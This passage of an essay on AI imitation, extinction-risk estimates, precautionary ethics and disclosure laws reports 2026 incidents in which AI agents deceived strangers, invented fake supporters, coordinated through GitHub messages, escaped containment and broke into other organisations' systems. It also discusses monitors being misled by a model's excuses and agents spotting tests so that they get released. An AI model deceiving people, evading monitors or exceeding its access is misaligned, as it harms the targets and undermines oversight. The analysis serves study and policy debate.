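None of these steps required a person to believe that an agent was human. The agents wrote to each other and were trying to fool a computer program. They needed to be good at finding weaknesses in software and at working together, and an agent could have both abilities and still fail every Turing test. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to establish whether an agent took active steps to deceive people, which would make it easier to compare cases with and without impersonation.

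Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them.

Agents that attacked computers succeeded several times, while the agent that tried to fool a software maintainer failed. There are far too few cases to conclude that people are harder to deceive than computers are to break into, especially as the models and tasks differed. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains in Scientific American that commentators have lumped the incidents together even though different failures caused them. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic's were connected by accident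 and AISI's were connected on purpose. He thinks nobody was monitoring any of them properly.

### How often, and how far

A case from July 2026 shows that an AI agent can invent people to deceive a stranger without being told to. Before then, it was reasonable to doubt that this had ever happened. AISI says it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

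Case reports are a poor way to show how often something happens, because the rate depends on what we count. Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work for break-ins like its first three and found only four of comparable severity, or about one in 120 million. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how likely an agent is to misbehave in an ordinary office.

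AISI's figure comes from a hard task run with internet access and the filters turned off. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Anthropic's figure has the opposite problem, because its first scan found no sign of internet access in about 98% of the transcripts, and a model without internet access can't break into anything online. If we count only the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, the rate is about one in 2.3 million.

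Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed the fourth because the transcripts of the model involved weren't in the set. Järviniemi and colleagues add that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may be misled by the model's excuses, and that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged one of the company's own incidents for this reason. AISI has also searched its records, and had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

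Impersonation is especially hard to count because people don't complain about an impostor they never detect. The false tip went unnoticed for over two months, and Anthropic found it only because it kept logs of its own tests. A criminal running an agent at home has no reason to publish his logs. Newspapers, however, report the strangest cases, so their readers may come to think such behavior is common among agents.

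None of these cases gives a rate from which we could estimate the danger to the species. AISI ended the Mythos 5 incident by switching off machines that it owned. To threaten humanity, an agent would have to keep going after people noticed it, on computers that they couldn't find or depended on too much to turn off, and would need some way of doing serious physical harm. In the Mythos 5 and Hugging Face incidents, agents took some of the early steps, such as deceiving strangers, cooperating with each other and getting into other people's systems. From a thousand more such incidents we could learn a good deal about how common those steps are, but very little about whether an agent could manage the later ones.

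## How likely a danger must be before ethics calls for action

We can't infer how likely a catastrophe is from the incidents of 2026, so the alternative is to ask people who might know. Their estimates range from 0% to 100%, and governments and companies have to decide what to do in the meantime.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey to ask AI researchers for a probability. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences responded, about 15% of those contacted. Nearly all of them answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

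| Cause named in the question | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. According to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%, so researchers disagree widely even though the median is 5%.

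The median answer in the second row, for a disaster caused by losing control of AI, was twice the median for such a disaster caused by AI in any way, as it had been in 2022. This is odd, because losing control is only one of those ways and can't be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to believe in when they are told how it would happen.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts about AI. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). These aren't estimates of extinction,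 since most people could survive such a catastrophe.

Forecasters disagree more about extinction itself. In a tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported on in 2023, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%.

Some forecasts sound more alarming than they are because they define catastrophe broadly. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030. On average, the experts gave false information from AI a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nobody took new precautions. But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so fraud could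 count as catastrophic without killing anybody. If we value a life at $10 million, a million deaths are 100 times as bad as a loss of $100 billion.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But people can be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

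All these extinction questions concern advanced AI in general, not machines that pass for human, so a researcher could answer 5% and think the Turing test had nothing to do with it. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a University College London survey that asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most. About 26 people out of 3,718, or 0.7%, mentioned the difficulty of telling AI from humans.

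In the survey of 4,260 researchers reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) take this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. The result does count against the idea that AI researchers think about little else, but it doesn't contradict the 5% median. Someone who worries mostly about her leaking roof may still think there is a small chance of a fire and buy insurance against it.

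### What a guess is worth without a track record

We can check a weather forecaster's 5% chances of rain by seeing whether it rains on about one in 20 of those days. We can't check forecasts of human extinction this way, so we can only look at how well the same people do on other questions.

The AI researchers' forecasts are inconsistent. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every *occupation*, and the even-chance date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

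The researchers also expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI helped to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about three years after the survey. Being wrong about speed doesn't necessarily make the researchers wrong about danger, but the forecasting panel thinks rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. If the panel is right, researchers who expected slow progress may have underestimated the danger.

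People may also say 5% when they mean something far smaller. In one of Karger's studies, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. That's probably right, but it doesn't show that people who say 5% have a settled view.

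Worried people may also be more willing to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed a doomer's perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Selection can affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a very similar question among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on AI risk.

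Grace has good evidence that activists didn't produce the result. Her invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and the median was still 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than humans. But that last finding also makes the 5% look less like the product of expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly finds that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

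More thought doesn't necessarily bring people into agreement either. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI spent weeks examining each other's arguments. At the end, the median sceptic still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%, and the median worried participant at about 20%.

We cannot settle the matter by asking the machines either. Kauk put Grace's first question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers vary far less than the researchers' do, but 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, surveys or similar sources, so the models are probably repeating what people have written.

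The surveys show that some people who work in AI take the danger seriously, but they give us no reason to prefer an estimate of 5% to one of 1% or 10%. A sensible policy shouldn't depend on any one of these numbers being right.

### Giving more weight to the worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that we could decide whether to act against a danger even without a reliable estimate of its probability. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that when experts disagree about a technology that could threaten humanity's existence, we should give more weight to the pessimistic forecast than to the optimistic one.

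One of his reasons was that nature changes in small steps and can survive mistakes, while modern technology makes enormous changes quickly. Another was that technology gains momentum. People are free to decide whether to take the first step, but by the time they see the consequences, too much may depend on the technology for them to give it up. The second reason fits the argument about gradual disempowerment rather well.

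His main reason was that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, because it isn't theirs alone to risk. People may bet their own savings, and most of us accept that our actions put others at some risk, but this bet would include everyone who hasn't agreed to it, as well as people not yet born, who can't agree. If an AI company's own staff think there is a 5% chance that its product will kill everyone, they have no right to take that chance on our behalf, even if they think we will probably survive.

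Jonas allowed an exception for a statesman whose country faces destruction, who may risk its existence in a war to save it. A statesman may not take the same risk to make a prosperous country more prosperous, Jonas thought, because we can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

This exception to Jonas's rule might permit building an ultraintelligent machine. I. J. Good believed that human survival depended on building one early. If he was right, building it is a gamble to avoid destruction. People who hope that AI will prevent pandemics make a milder version of the same argument.

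The forecasting panel's figures don't support Good's argument. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from *any* cause by 2100 at 15%. If it progresses slowly, the median forecast for a catastrophe from AI is 2%, about 30% of the total, which implies a total of roughly 7%. This comparison is rough because the 7% is calculated from medians. Still, these experts seem to expect fast progress in AI to add more danger than it removes, which makes it hard to justify the gamble as self-defence.

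Jonas wanted us to treat a doubtful but possible disaster as if it were certain, provided it was grave enough. The weakness of this rule is that almost any disaster is possible, and he didn't say clearly how much evidence a forecast needs before the rule applies.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the view that a serious enough possible harm can justify action before anyone has proved that the harm is likely. Some versions of the principle are much stronger than others.

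The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Governments agreed that when serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions. The declaration doesn't require anyone to ban anything, and because the precautions must be cost-effective, someone still has to weigh their benefits against their cost.

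A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners adopted a stronger version, the Wingspread Statement, in 1998. They wanted precautions whenever an activity threatened harm, even if nobody had fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to carry it out. Applied to AI, the weak version means that a government should not wait for proof of danger before paying for inspectors, whereas the strong version means that a company should not release a model until it has shown that the model is safe.

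The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including the precautions it calls for. For example, a new AI system might escape control, but it might also find a treatment that saves thousands of people a year, so both releasing it and holding it back raise a threat of harm. People who think the principle gives a clear answer usually consider only one of these threats.

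Sunstein's objection is convincing against a principle that applies to every kind of harm, but less so against one limited to irreversible harms. Delaying a medicine lets people die, but the survivors can change the policy. Philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) also tried to defend the principle by limiting it. He would guard against the worst outcome only if we can't estimate the probabilities reliably, have little to gain by taking the risk, and face a realistic chance of an unacceptable outcome. AI arguably meets the first and third conditions, but many people think we have a great deal to gain from it.

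### How a small probability can dominate

In expected-value reasoning, you multiply the number of lives at stake by the chance of losing them, then by the share of that risk a precaution would remove. The precaution is worth taking if the result is larger than the number of lives that would be lost by taking it.

Two invented measures illustrate the trade-off in a world of 8 billion people. The first, a programme of safety checks on new models, uses money that could have saved 10,000 people in hospitals and removes 1% of the risk of extinction from AI. The second, a ten-year halt to advanced AI, delays medicines that would have saved 40 million people and halves the risk. The estimates of that risk come from the median superforecaster and the median expert in Karger's tournament.

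| | Safety checks | Ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| Lives the measure costs | 10,000 | 40 million |
| Expected lives saved if the risk is 0.38% | 304,000 | 15.2 million |
| Expected lives saved if the risk is 3% | 2.4 million | 120 million |
| Risk at which the measure breaks even | 0.0125% | 1% |

The checks are worth it on either estimate, and would be even if the superforecasters' figure were 30 times too high. The halt is worth it on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. The probability at which action becomes ethically required therefore depends on what the precaution costs. A cheap precaution needs a risk of only about one in 8,000, while an expensive one needs a risk of about one in 100.

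If we also count future people, and suppose that 800 billion of them would live if humanity survived, then about 100 times as many lives would be lost to extinction, and the halt would break even at a risk of about 0.01%. Counting future people is much more controversial than the earlier steps, because some philosophers think that people who are never born lose nothing. But for anyone who does count them, the risk of extinction outweighs almost every other consideration, even at probabilities that most people would ignore.

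Judging dangers by their expected loss can justify acting on baseless claims. Suppose a man writes to the government that everyone will die unless it bans violins. An official thinks this is nonsense but can't be completely sure, so she gives it one chance in ten million. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 800 lives. Banning violins would kill nobody, so by this reasoning she ought to ban them. If the man then claims that 800 billion future lives are at stake, she ought to go to even more trouble. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

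The official made up her figure of one in ten million. She has no more reason to think that violins will kill everybody than that banning them will, so the two imaginary dangers cancel out. A tiny probability should influence her only if she has evidence that one danger is more likely than the other.

This is why it matters whether a danger is concrete. People can name several sequences of steps that lead from AI to extinction, but none that lead there from violins. In 2026 observers saw some of the early steps, when AI agents deceived strangers, coordinated with each other and broke into other organisations' computers. Nobody has seen the later steps, and estimates of how likely the whole sequence is vary enormously. But even 0.38% is far larger than the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's mugging so strange. People insure their houses against fire, which is less likely than that in a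 typical year.

The argument is much weaker for imitation alone. Suppose the risk from AI is 3%, and a tenth of that risk comes from scenarios in which a machine would need to pose as a person. Preventing all such imitation would then reduce the risk by at most 0.3 percentage points, and by less if the machine could find another way. That reduction would still be worth a lot by this calculation, but we can't tell from the survey figures whether "a tenth" is anywhere near the truth.

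### Does fear of extinction distract from present harm?

Some critics think this discussion focuses on the wrong danger. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued since her essay *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that AI systems are artefacts that people design, own and are responsible for. In her view, the real dangers lie in what those people do with the machines, and talk of a machine's own intentions helps its owners avoid blame.

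The fraud figures and the influence campaigns support her view, since people chose to commit the fraud and run the campaigns. The AI researchers also support it, at least in their priorities. Karanam reports that nearly a quarter of them named misuse, malicious use, overuse or uncritical use as their main worry.

The incidents of July 2026 fit Bryson's account less well. Nobody told Mythos 5 to invent supporters for its malware, and OpenAI didn't ask its agents to attack Hugging Face. "Misuse" is the wrong word for a test that went wrong in ways the testers didn't intend. But people did connect Mythos 5 to the internet, switch off its filters and fail to watch it closely. Bryson's point about responsibility therefore still holds, even though her account of where danger comes from looks too narrow. We can hold a company responsible for an agent's actions and still worry that the agent will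 do something nobody wanted.

In *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi called "true AI" logically possible but utterly implausible, and complained that worrying about it distracts people from real evils. His first claim has held up poorly. The machines of 2026 may not have minds in Floridi's sense, but about 700 agents still joined in an attack.

The second half is a claim about how people behave, so researchers can test it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read headlines about AI threatening humanity's survival, while others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout,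 participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

That is good evidence against the simplest version of Floridi's complaint. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats such complaints as generally false. The experiment doesn't quite support that, because a reader can have two worries at once more easily than a parliament can debate two bills. Money and officials' time are limited, and money spent on research into runaway machines can't also help victims of fraud. Testing for that kind of distraction would require following budgets and legislation over several years.

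Fear of extinction may also be too weak a motive to draw much attention away from other concerns. In Jain's poll, a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't rank AI among their top issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who want action to prevent extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

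### Duties that don't depend on the number

Some duties hold even if the chance of extinction is zero. People shouldn't use a machine to deceive someone about whether she is talking to a human, unless she has agreed to it, as volunteers in an experiment do. The deception takes away her chance to decide whom to trust, and it has already cost people a lot of money. Dennett thought it could also end a society's democracy, but the duty holds even if he was wrong.

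Anyone who runs an AI agent also has a duty to know what it is doing and be able to stop it. AISI took three days to notice what Mythos 5 was doing, and Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The benefit to the software developers and the detectives would have been reason enough to monitor the agents more closely. Logs and off switches would also help against a more dangerous agent, at least until it became capable enough to get around them.

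Disagreement about the probability of danger creates a third duty. If it could be 0.1% or 20%, it is worth spending a lot on research to find out more, and companies with relevant evidence should share it. People who disagree about the danger can agree on this. In Grace's survey, 70% of the researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, including many who thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one.

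Most of the burden of acting should fall on those who can reduce the danger. Saeri and colleagues' experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks, but gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. That seems right, because it would be unreasonable to make the public responsible for recognising cloned voices when most judges can't recognise a machine after 15 minutes of conversation.

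Other measures are justified only if the danger is fairly likely and the measure would reduce it. A long halt to advanced AI, a permanent limit on what machines can do, or a system that checks the identity of everyone online would place a heavy burden on people who might never have come to harm. If only careful companies obeyed a halt, the delays to medicine could lead to as many deaths as under a full halt, while removing very little of the risk.

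Jonas would object that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, since the companies are risking everybody's lives. He is right that consent matters, and an expected-value calculation leaves it out. But a halt also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including patients who would die waiting for a treatment. If the risk is 3%, it is hard to see how a company could justify going ahead over the public's objections. If it is 0.1%, the patients have the better case, unless we give great weight to people who haven't been born.

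## Disclosure duties, bans and limits on capability

Researchers and lawmakers have proposed rules against AI imitating people and limits on how capable AI systems may become. A law that requires chatbots to be labeled as AI won't stop an AI agent from breaking into a bank's computers, and a limit on capability won't help someone who has already sent her savings to a chatbot posing as a widower. The proposals against imitation are older, and several countries and states have turned them into law.

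### Artificial flowers

Near the end of *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said he hoped and believed that people would put "no great efforts" into giving machines distinctively human features that have nothing to do with intellect, such as the shape of the body. He thought such attempts futile and expected the results to be unpleasant in the way that artificial flowers are. But he declined to comfort his listeners by naming some human trait that no machine could imitate.

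This was more a matter of taste than of ethics, since Turing didn't suggest that a machine with a human body would deceive anybody. Yet many of the features that help machines pass today are the kind he hoped engineers would not add. Tavus gave Griffin a face that nods, and GPT-4.5 won twice as many games when it was prompted to play a young person who used slang. Turing's game encourages this, because a machine that plays it well has to pretend to be bad at arithmetic. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) points out that the game challenges the idea that designers shouldn't make machines that people will mistake for humans.

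### A red flag for machines

In *Turing's Red Flag*, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) proposed a law that would require designers to make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and require the systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. He named it after a British act of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. He meant the law to cover self-driving cars as well as chatbots.

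Walsh argues on moral grounds that people have a right to know about a possible danger while society is still getting used to a new technology, so that they can decide for themselves what to do. A poker player may not want to play against a program that never gets tired, and a driver in fog might follow an autonomous car more closely because its radar can detect the road ahead. Disclosure matters in these cases even if the machine isn't trying to harm or deceive anyone.

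He admits that the 1865 act restricted cars more than safety required, and that the railways profited from it. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1896. By 1926 Britain had 1.7 million vehicles and one serious road injury a year for every 13 of them, which suggests that drivers still needed rules, though not a person with a flag for each vehicle. Businesses that compete with AI might likewise support a disclosure law for selfish reasons, and it might still be a good law.

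Walsh also accepts that some machines might do good by seeming human, such as characters in interactive fiction or, more controversially, companions for the elderly. These cases differ mostly in whether the person has consented. Someone who plays a detective game knows that the suspects may be programs and has agreed to the pretence, but a man with dementia who mistakes a robot for his daughter hasn't, even if it makes him happier. A set of British principles already opposed deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users. Joanna Bryson helped to write the principles, and *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) reproduces them.

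Requiring a machine to identify itself seems easier to justify than forbidding it to resemble a person. Once a machine has told a caller what it is, a natural voice deceives nobody and may be easier to understand than a robotic one. But an announcement at the start may not be enough in a friendship that lasts for months, or with a small child.

### Outlawing counterfeit people

Dennett wanted to go much further than Walsh. According to Daily Nous, he called for laws against making counterfeit people and against "passing along" those made by others. Walsh's rule mainly protects the person in the conversation, while Dennett wanted to protect trust in general.

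He proposed hidden marks like the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes that many photocopiers recognise and refuse to copy. Phones, computers and televisions would look for the marks and warn their owners. Disabling the marks would carry "horrific penalties". Makers would be liable for any misuse of their products and of their products' products.

Text is harder to mark than banknotes. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published one method in 2023. Before a model picks each word, a secret rule splits the vocabulary at random into two halves, "green" and "red", and the model is made more likely to pick a green word. A detector uses the same rule to count the green words. A human writer who doesn't know the rule will use about half green words.

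Suppose the marked model uses 70% green words. A 200-word message from it would contain about 140, which a human would reach by chance less than once in 100 million messages. A 20-word message would contain about 14, which a human would reach about 6% of the time. The mark therefore works well on essays but badly on short messages, such as those on dating apps. Someone can also erase it by rewording the text, or avoid it by using a downloaded model with the marking turned off.

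Dennett's rule would give companies a strong reason to prevent misuse of their systems, but holding them liable for "any misuse" goes too far. If a chatbot helps a shy man write an honest letter and a swindler later copies it, it's hard to see what the company did wrong. It would be fairer to hold companies liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. A company would still have to pay if it sold ready-made fake girlfriends to people it knew were running scams.

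A disclosure rule can also conflict with free speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A rule that only requires the label "I am a bot" doesn't reveal who runs the bot, so it can mostly preserve anonymity. But enforcing the rule can threaten anonymity, because a government's critic whom a website wrongly suspects of being a bot may have to show her identity card to stay online.

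The most obvious objection to a labelling rule is that criminals will ignore it. A swindler who already risks prison for fraud won't worry much about an extra fine for an unlabelled chatbot. The rule could even help him. Suppose that out of every 100 strangers online, 60 are human, 30 are machines run by honest companies and 10 are machines run by swindlers. With no labels, there is a 40% chance that a stranger is a machine. If all the honest machines are labelled, an unlabelled stranger has only a 14% chance of being a machine. People would then be right to trust unlabelled strangers more, and swindlers would benefit.

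Still, under a disclosure duty, a prosecutor can bring a case by showing that an account was an undisclosed bot, without finding a victim who lost money, and a website can remove the account before it defrauds anyone. The duty also influences companies that want to obey the law, which make most of the models that swindlers use.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest disclosure duty in force. California has a law on bots and another on companion chatbots, and New York has had a law on AI companions since November 2025.

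| Law | Who must act | What they must tell people | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | That they are dealing with an AI, from the start, unless it is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's bot law | Anyone who uses a bot to deceive people into a sale or a vote | That it is a bot | Up to $2,500 per violation under the state's general law on unfair competition |
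| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | That it isn't human, if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors get this anyway, with reminders every three hours | Damages of $1,000 per violation, or the actual loss if greater |
| New York's companion law | Operators of AI companions | That they aren't talking to a human, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |

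The EU recently postponed much of its AI Act, but this duty, set out in Article 50, took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law known as the AI Omnibus moved the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. Within Article 50, the only delay was for providers of generative systems already on the market, who had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

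The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the disclosure duty strictly, though they aren't binding on courts. A provider can call it "obvious" that a user is dealing with an AI system only if an average person would have almost no doubt, and can't rely on this at all if the public, including children, can use the system. A notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is the word "assistant". When Walsh asked Siri in 2015 whether it was human, it answered that it was an assistant and that this was all that mattered. Under the guidelines, a system should disclose what it is whenever someone asks.

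AI agents must also disclose themselves to strangers they are reasonably likely to deal with, such as a hotel clerk taking a booking. The guidelines add that an agent should disclose whose agent it is, whereas the European Commission's *Article 50* requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. Naming the owner would make it easier to hold somebody responsible, but it would also remove the owner's anonymity, which a plain "I am a bot" preserves.

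Article 50 exempts some uses of AI from disclosure. Police may use an undercover AI agent if the law authorises it, although a chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must identify itself. Scientists may hide a machine's nature to test whether people can tell it from a human, so Walsh's worry that a red flag law would get in the way of Turing tests hasn't come true in Europe. The duty to disclose also covers only direct interaction. If a swindler copies a chatbot's replies into a dating app by hand, he has been told that he is using an AI, and nobody has to tell the victim. He is still committing fraud, but Article 50 doesn't seem to give the victim any extra protection.

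Little is known about compliance. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content. But the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the code covers marks and labels on content, so signing it does not show whether a company's chatbots disclose that they are AI. National authorities handle most enforcement, and by March 2026 only 8 of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their official contact point, though the deadline was August 2025.

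California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is much narrower. It applies only when someone uses a bot intending both to mislead a person about its identity and to deceive them about the content, in order to sell something or influence a vote. The covert bots on Reddit weren't selling anything or campaigning in an election, so the law would probably not have applied to them. A fake widower who asks for a gift isn't making a sale either. The law also exempts the platforms where the bots operate, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019).

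The State of California's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, but excludes customer service bots, simple voice assistants and most video game characters. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects companies to be unsure whether general-purpose chatbots count. Operators must also have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports won't include how many users knew they were talking to a machine. New York's rule is simpler because operators must tell users they are talking to a machine whether or not anyone would be fooled.

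California has since gone beyond disclosure. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's support. The law limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. ChatGPT doesn't pose as a human, so labelling it as a machine would not have addressed this kind of harm. Labels also did little to make machines less persuasive in most of the experiments that tested them.

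### Proving that someone is human

Walsh suggested that if autonomous cars became better drivers than people, we might start marking the human drivers instead. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, similarly proposed giving people a digital credential for the internet that proves they are human without revealing who they are. A swindler's bot could still omit the label identifying it as a bot, but it couldn't easily obtain a credential.

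Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to prove something while revealing nothing else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

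A personhood credential could work like this:

1. You visit an office that checks that you are a real person and haven't enrolled before. Your phone makes up a secret number and gives the office a scrambled version of it, which goes on a public list.
2. When a website asks whether you are human, your phone proves that it knows the secret behind *one* of the entries on the list, without showing which.
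3. Your phone also combines the secret with the website's name to produce a pseudonym. You always get the same pseudonym on the same site, so you can't open 1,000 accounts there. On another site you get a different one, and nobody can link the two.

So the office can identify you but can't see which sites you visit, and each site can confirm that you are a person without identifying you. This holds only while nobody can break the cryptography and the phone's software works correctly.

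The credential shows that a human enrolled, but not that a human is typing, because someone could rent his credential to a bot. If people charged $20 each, a propagandist who wanted 10,000 accounts on a forum would have to pay $200,000 and keep 10,000 people quiet, so the credential would make large campaigns much harder. But a romance swindler needs only one credential, and could use his own. The credential wouldn't have helped the accountant much either, because she needed to know whether a message came from her director, and any employee or criminal could prove that he was human.

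The office may have to collect identity documents or eye scans, which puts people's privacy at risk. A state that ran the only office could refuse to enrol its critics, and sites that required the credential would then shut them out. Having several offices would reduce that power, but if there were five, each person might collect five credentials. The permanent pseudonym also means that a wrongful ban from a site lasts for good, and that nobody can keep separate accounts for work and for a support group on the same site.

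Access is at least as serious a problem. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and others have no smartphone or can't travel to an office. People without the credential lose little if a website uses it only to let people post without limits, but a great deal if banks and public services require it. It would be better to keep the credential optional and use it where large numbers of fake people do the most damage, such as in public consultations.

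### Restricting machines that plan

In 2024 Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell published *Regulating advanced artificial agents* in *Science*. The paper proposes regulating long-term planning agents, whether or not they seem human. These are algorithms designed to make plans and to favour those predicted to serve a goal better over a long period. The main example is a reinforcement learning agent that developers train to maximise its score over a long time.

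Cohen explained the reasoning to Jakub Kraus, host of the Center for AI Policy Podcast. To find out whether a highly capable agent would escape from human control, you have to give it a chance to escape, and it might succeed. A fake chance works only until an agent recognises the test, behaves well and gets released. Even after years of successful tests on weaker agents, you wouldn't know when that was about to happen. The worry looks more practical now than it did in 2024, since newer Anthropic models flag possible tests far more often than Mythos 5 did.

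Cohen and his co-authors therefore want the law to forbid building such agents above a certain level of capability until somebody knows how to make them safe. Legislators would write the definition into law and choose measurable stand-ins for capability. Cohen told Kraus that some of the agents covered would be harmless and even magnificent, but that nobody knows how to tell which, so the ban would inevitably stop some good machines.

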